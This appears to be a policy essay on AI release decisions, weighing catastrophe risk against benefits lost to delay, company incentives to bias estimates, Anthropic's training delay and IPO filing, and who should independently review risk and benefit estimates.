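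Small risks also add up. A developer that accepts a 1% chance of serious harm with each release has an 18% chance of causing it at least once in 20 releases. The gains from the other releases may be large enough to pay for the damage from a $10 billion flaw, but nobody would be left to benefit from them after an unrecoverable disaster. The developer therefore needs to keep a running total of the risk of the most severe harms, as well as an estimate for each release.

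Irreversibility also matters for smaller harms. In the example, being able to withdraw a hosted model raised the threshold from 1.2% to 12%, so at a 5% chance of a flaw, the developer should offer hosted access now and wait before publishing the weights. Waiting keeps both options open, which is worth some delay if the developer expects to learn something. But patients' deaths during the delay are irreversible too, so irreversibility doesn't always favor caution.

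### Who gains from a wrong estimate

A developer that estimates both sides has reasons to bias both estimates. It earns revenue by releasing a model, but gets only part of the benefit to users and bears only part of the cost of a disaster. Suppose the three-month stage would cost the company $5 million a month in profit, and a flaw would cost it $500 million in lawsuits and lost customers. The stage would then benefit the company only if the chance of a flaw exceeded 6%. Between 1.2% and 6%, the company would make more money by releasing the model at once, although the public would be better off with the stage.

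But fear of blame gives labs a reason to withhold models, as it gives drug regulators a reason to withhold approval. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic, in the filing for its stock market listing, warns that inadequate safety measures could lead to incidents, regulatory intervention or damage to its reputation. It would be odd for a company to list the benefits its customers missed as a comparable danger to its business, unless those customers left for a rival.

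Caution can be profitable. Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the company announced the training delay. This is weak evidence that investors liked the delay itself, since the chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed new laws in the same essay and other news can move a share price. But if publicity from a staged release were worth $15 million to the company in the example, it would cover all of the company's lost profit, and the company would then have a reason to stage any model, however safe.

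In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or much of its lead for the sake of its mission. He also regards the present delay as a real sacrifice, and *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as calling six weeks "very substantial". Both claims could be true even if the company sometimes profits from caution. Outsiders can't tell whether the danger was real just from a company's decision to delay or release a model.

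A published estimate reduces these temptations a little, but only if someone checks it. A company that exaggerates the danger to attract attention would have to defend a high number, and its later record would count against it. A company that exaggerates the benefits would have to explain why so few customers switched.

### Who should check the estimates

Outsiders have begun to review the risk side. METR, an independent organization that tests AI models, examined part of Anthropic's February report in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. The review found that Anthropic had based one of its main judgments, that the model could not easily replace entry-level researchers, mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. An estimate of benefits could have a similar weakness, for instance if it relied on a few enthusiastic customers, and an outsider would be more likely than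 the lab to object.

Such reviews are still the exception. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI, an AI policy research organization, welcomes the Risk Reports but notes that they still largely rely on self-reporting. Anthropic's policy requires a full outside review only if a report covers a model that can automate AI research and omits information readers need to judge the risk. In April 2026, Anthropic also gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, the power to request a review and approve the reviewers (Anthropic, 2026). thezvi notes that the trust had not requested one for the August report.

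The reviewers' instructions cover whether the report contains enough information, how strong its reasoning is, where the reviewers disagree and how to reduce the risks further, but they don't specifically cover benefits. Anthropic looks for reviewers who understand tests for dangerous abilities and have no financial interest in the company. Both requirements are sensible, but an expert on biological weapons may not know how to value a programmer's time. Someone with experience measuring consumer surplus or running workplace experiments should check the analysis of benefits.

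The proposals for new laws have the same gap. Amodei's five principles cover risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies, limits on AI systems improving themselves, and a slower pace at the frontier, but not what users lose. The commentary in AI Frontiers comes closer, since it would accept a requirement that developers get an outside evaluation and document a considered release decision. That document could include both estimates. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, proposes a second prospectus on the risks to the public, which could also cover the benefits lost through delay.

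A government body would have more authority than a reviewer chosen by the company, and it could compare several developers' forecasts. Like the FDA, it would probably be blamed more for harm it allowed than for benefits it delayed, so its record should include both kinds of error. For a delay, it could check after a year whether the feared harm had appeared in similar models elsewhere, and how much people gained once they got access.

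The review must not become another long delay. Anthropic asks its outside reviewers to comment within 30 days, and in the example, holding the model back that long would cost users about $20 million. The reviewers could instead work during the staged release, or start with the two or three assumptions that affect the threshold most. Suppose such a review costs $500,000, and one time in 20 it persuades a developer to stage a model it would otherwise have released at once. If that model has a 2% chance of a flaw, staging it is worth about $34 million, so the average gain per review is $1.7 million, more than three times the review's cost.
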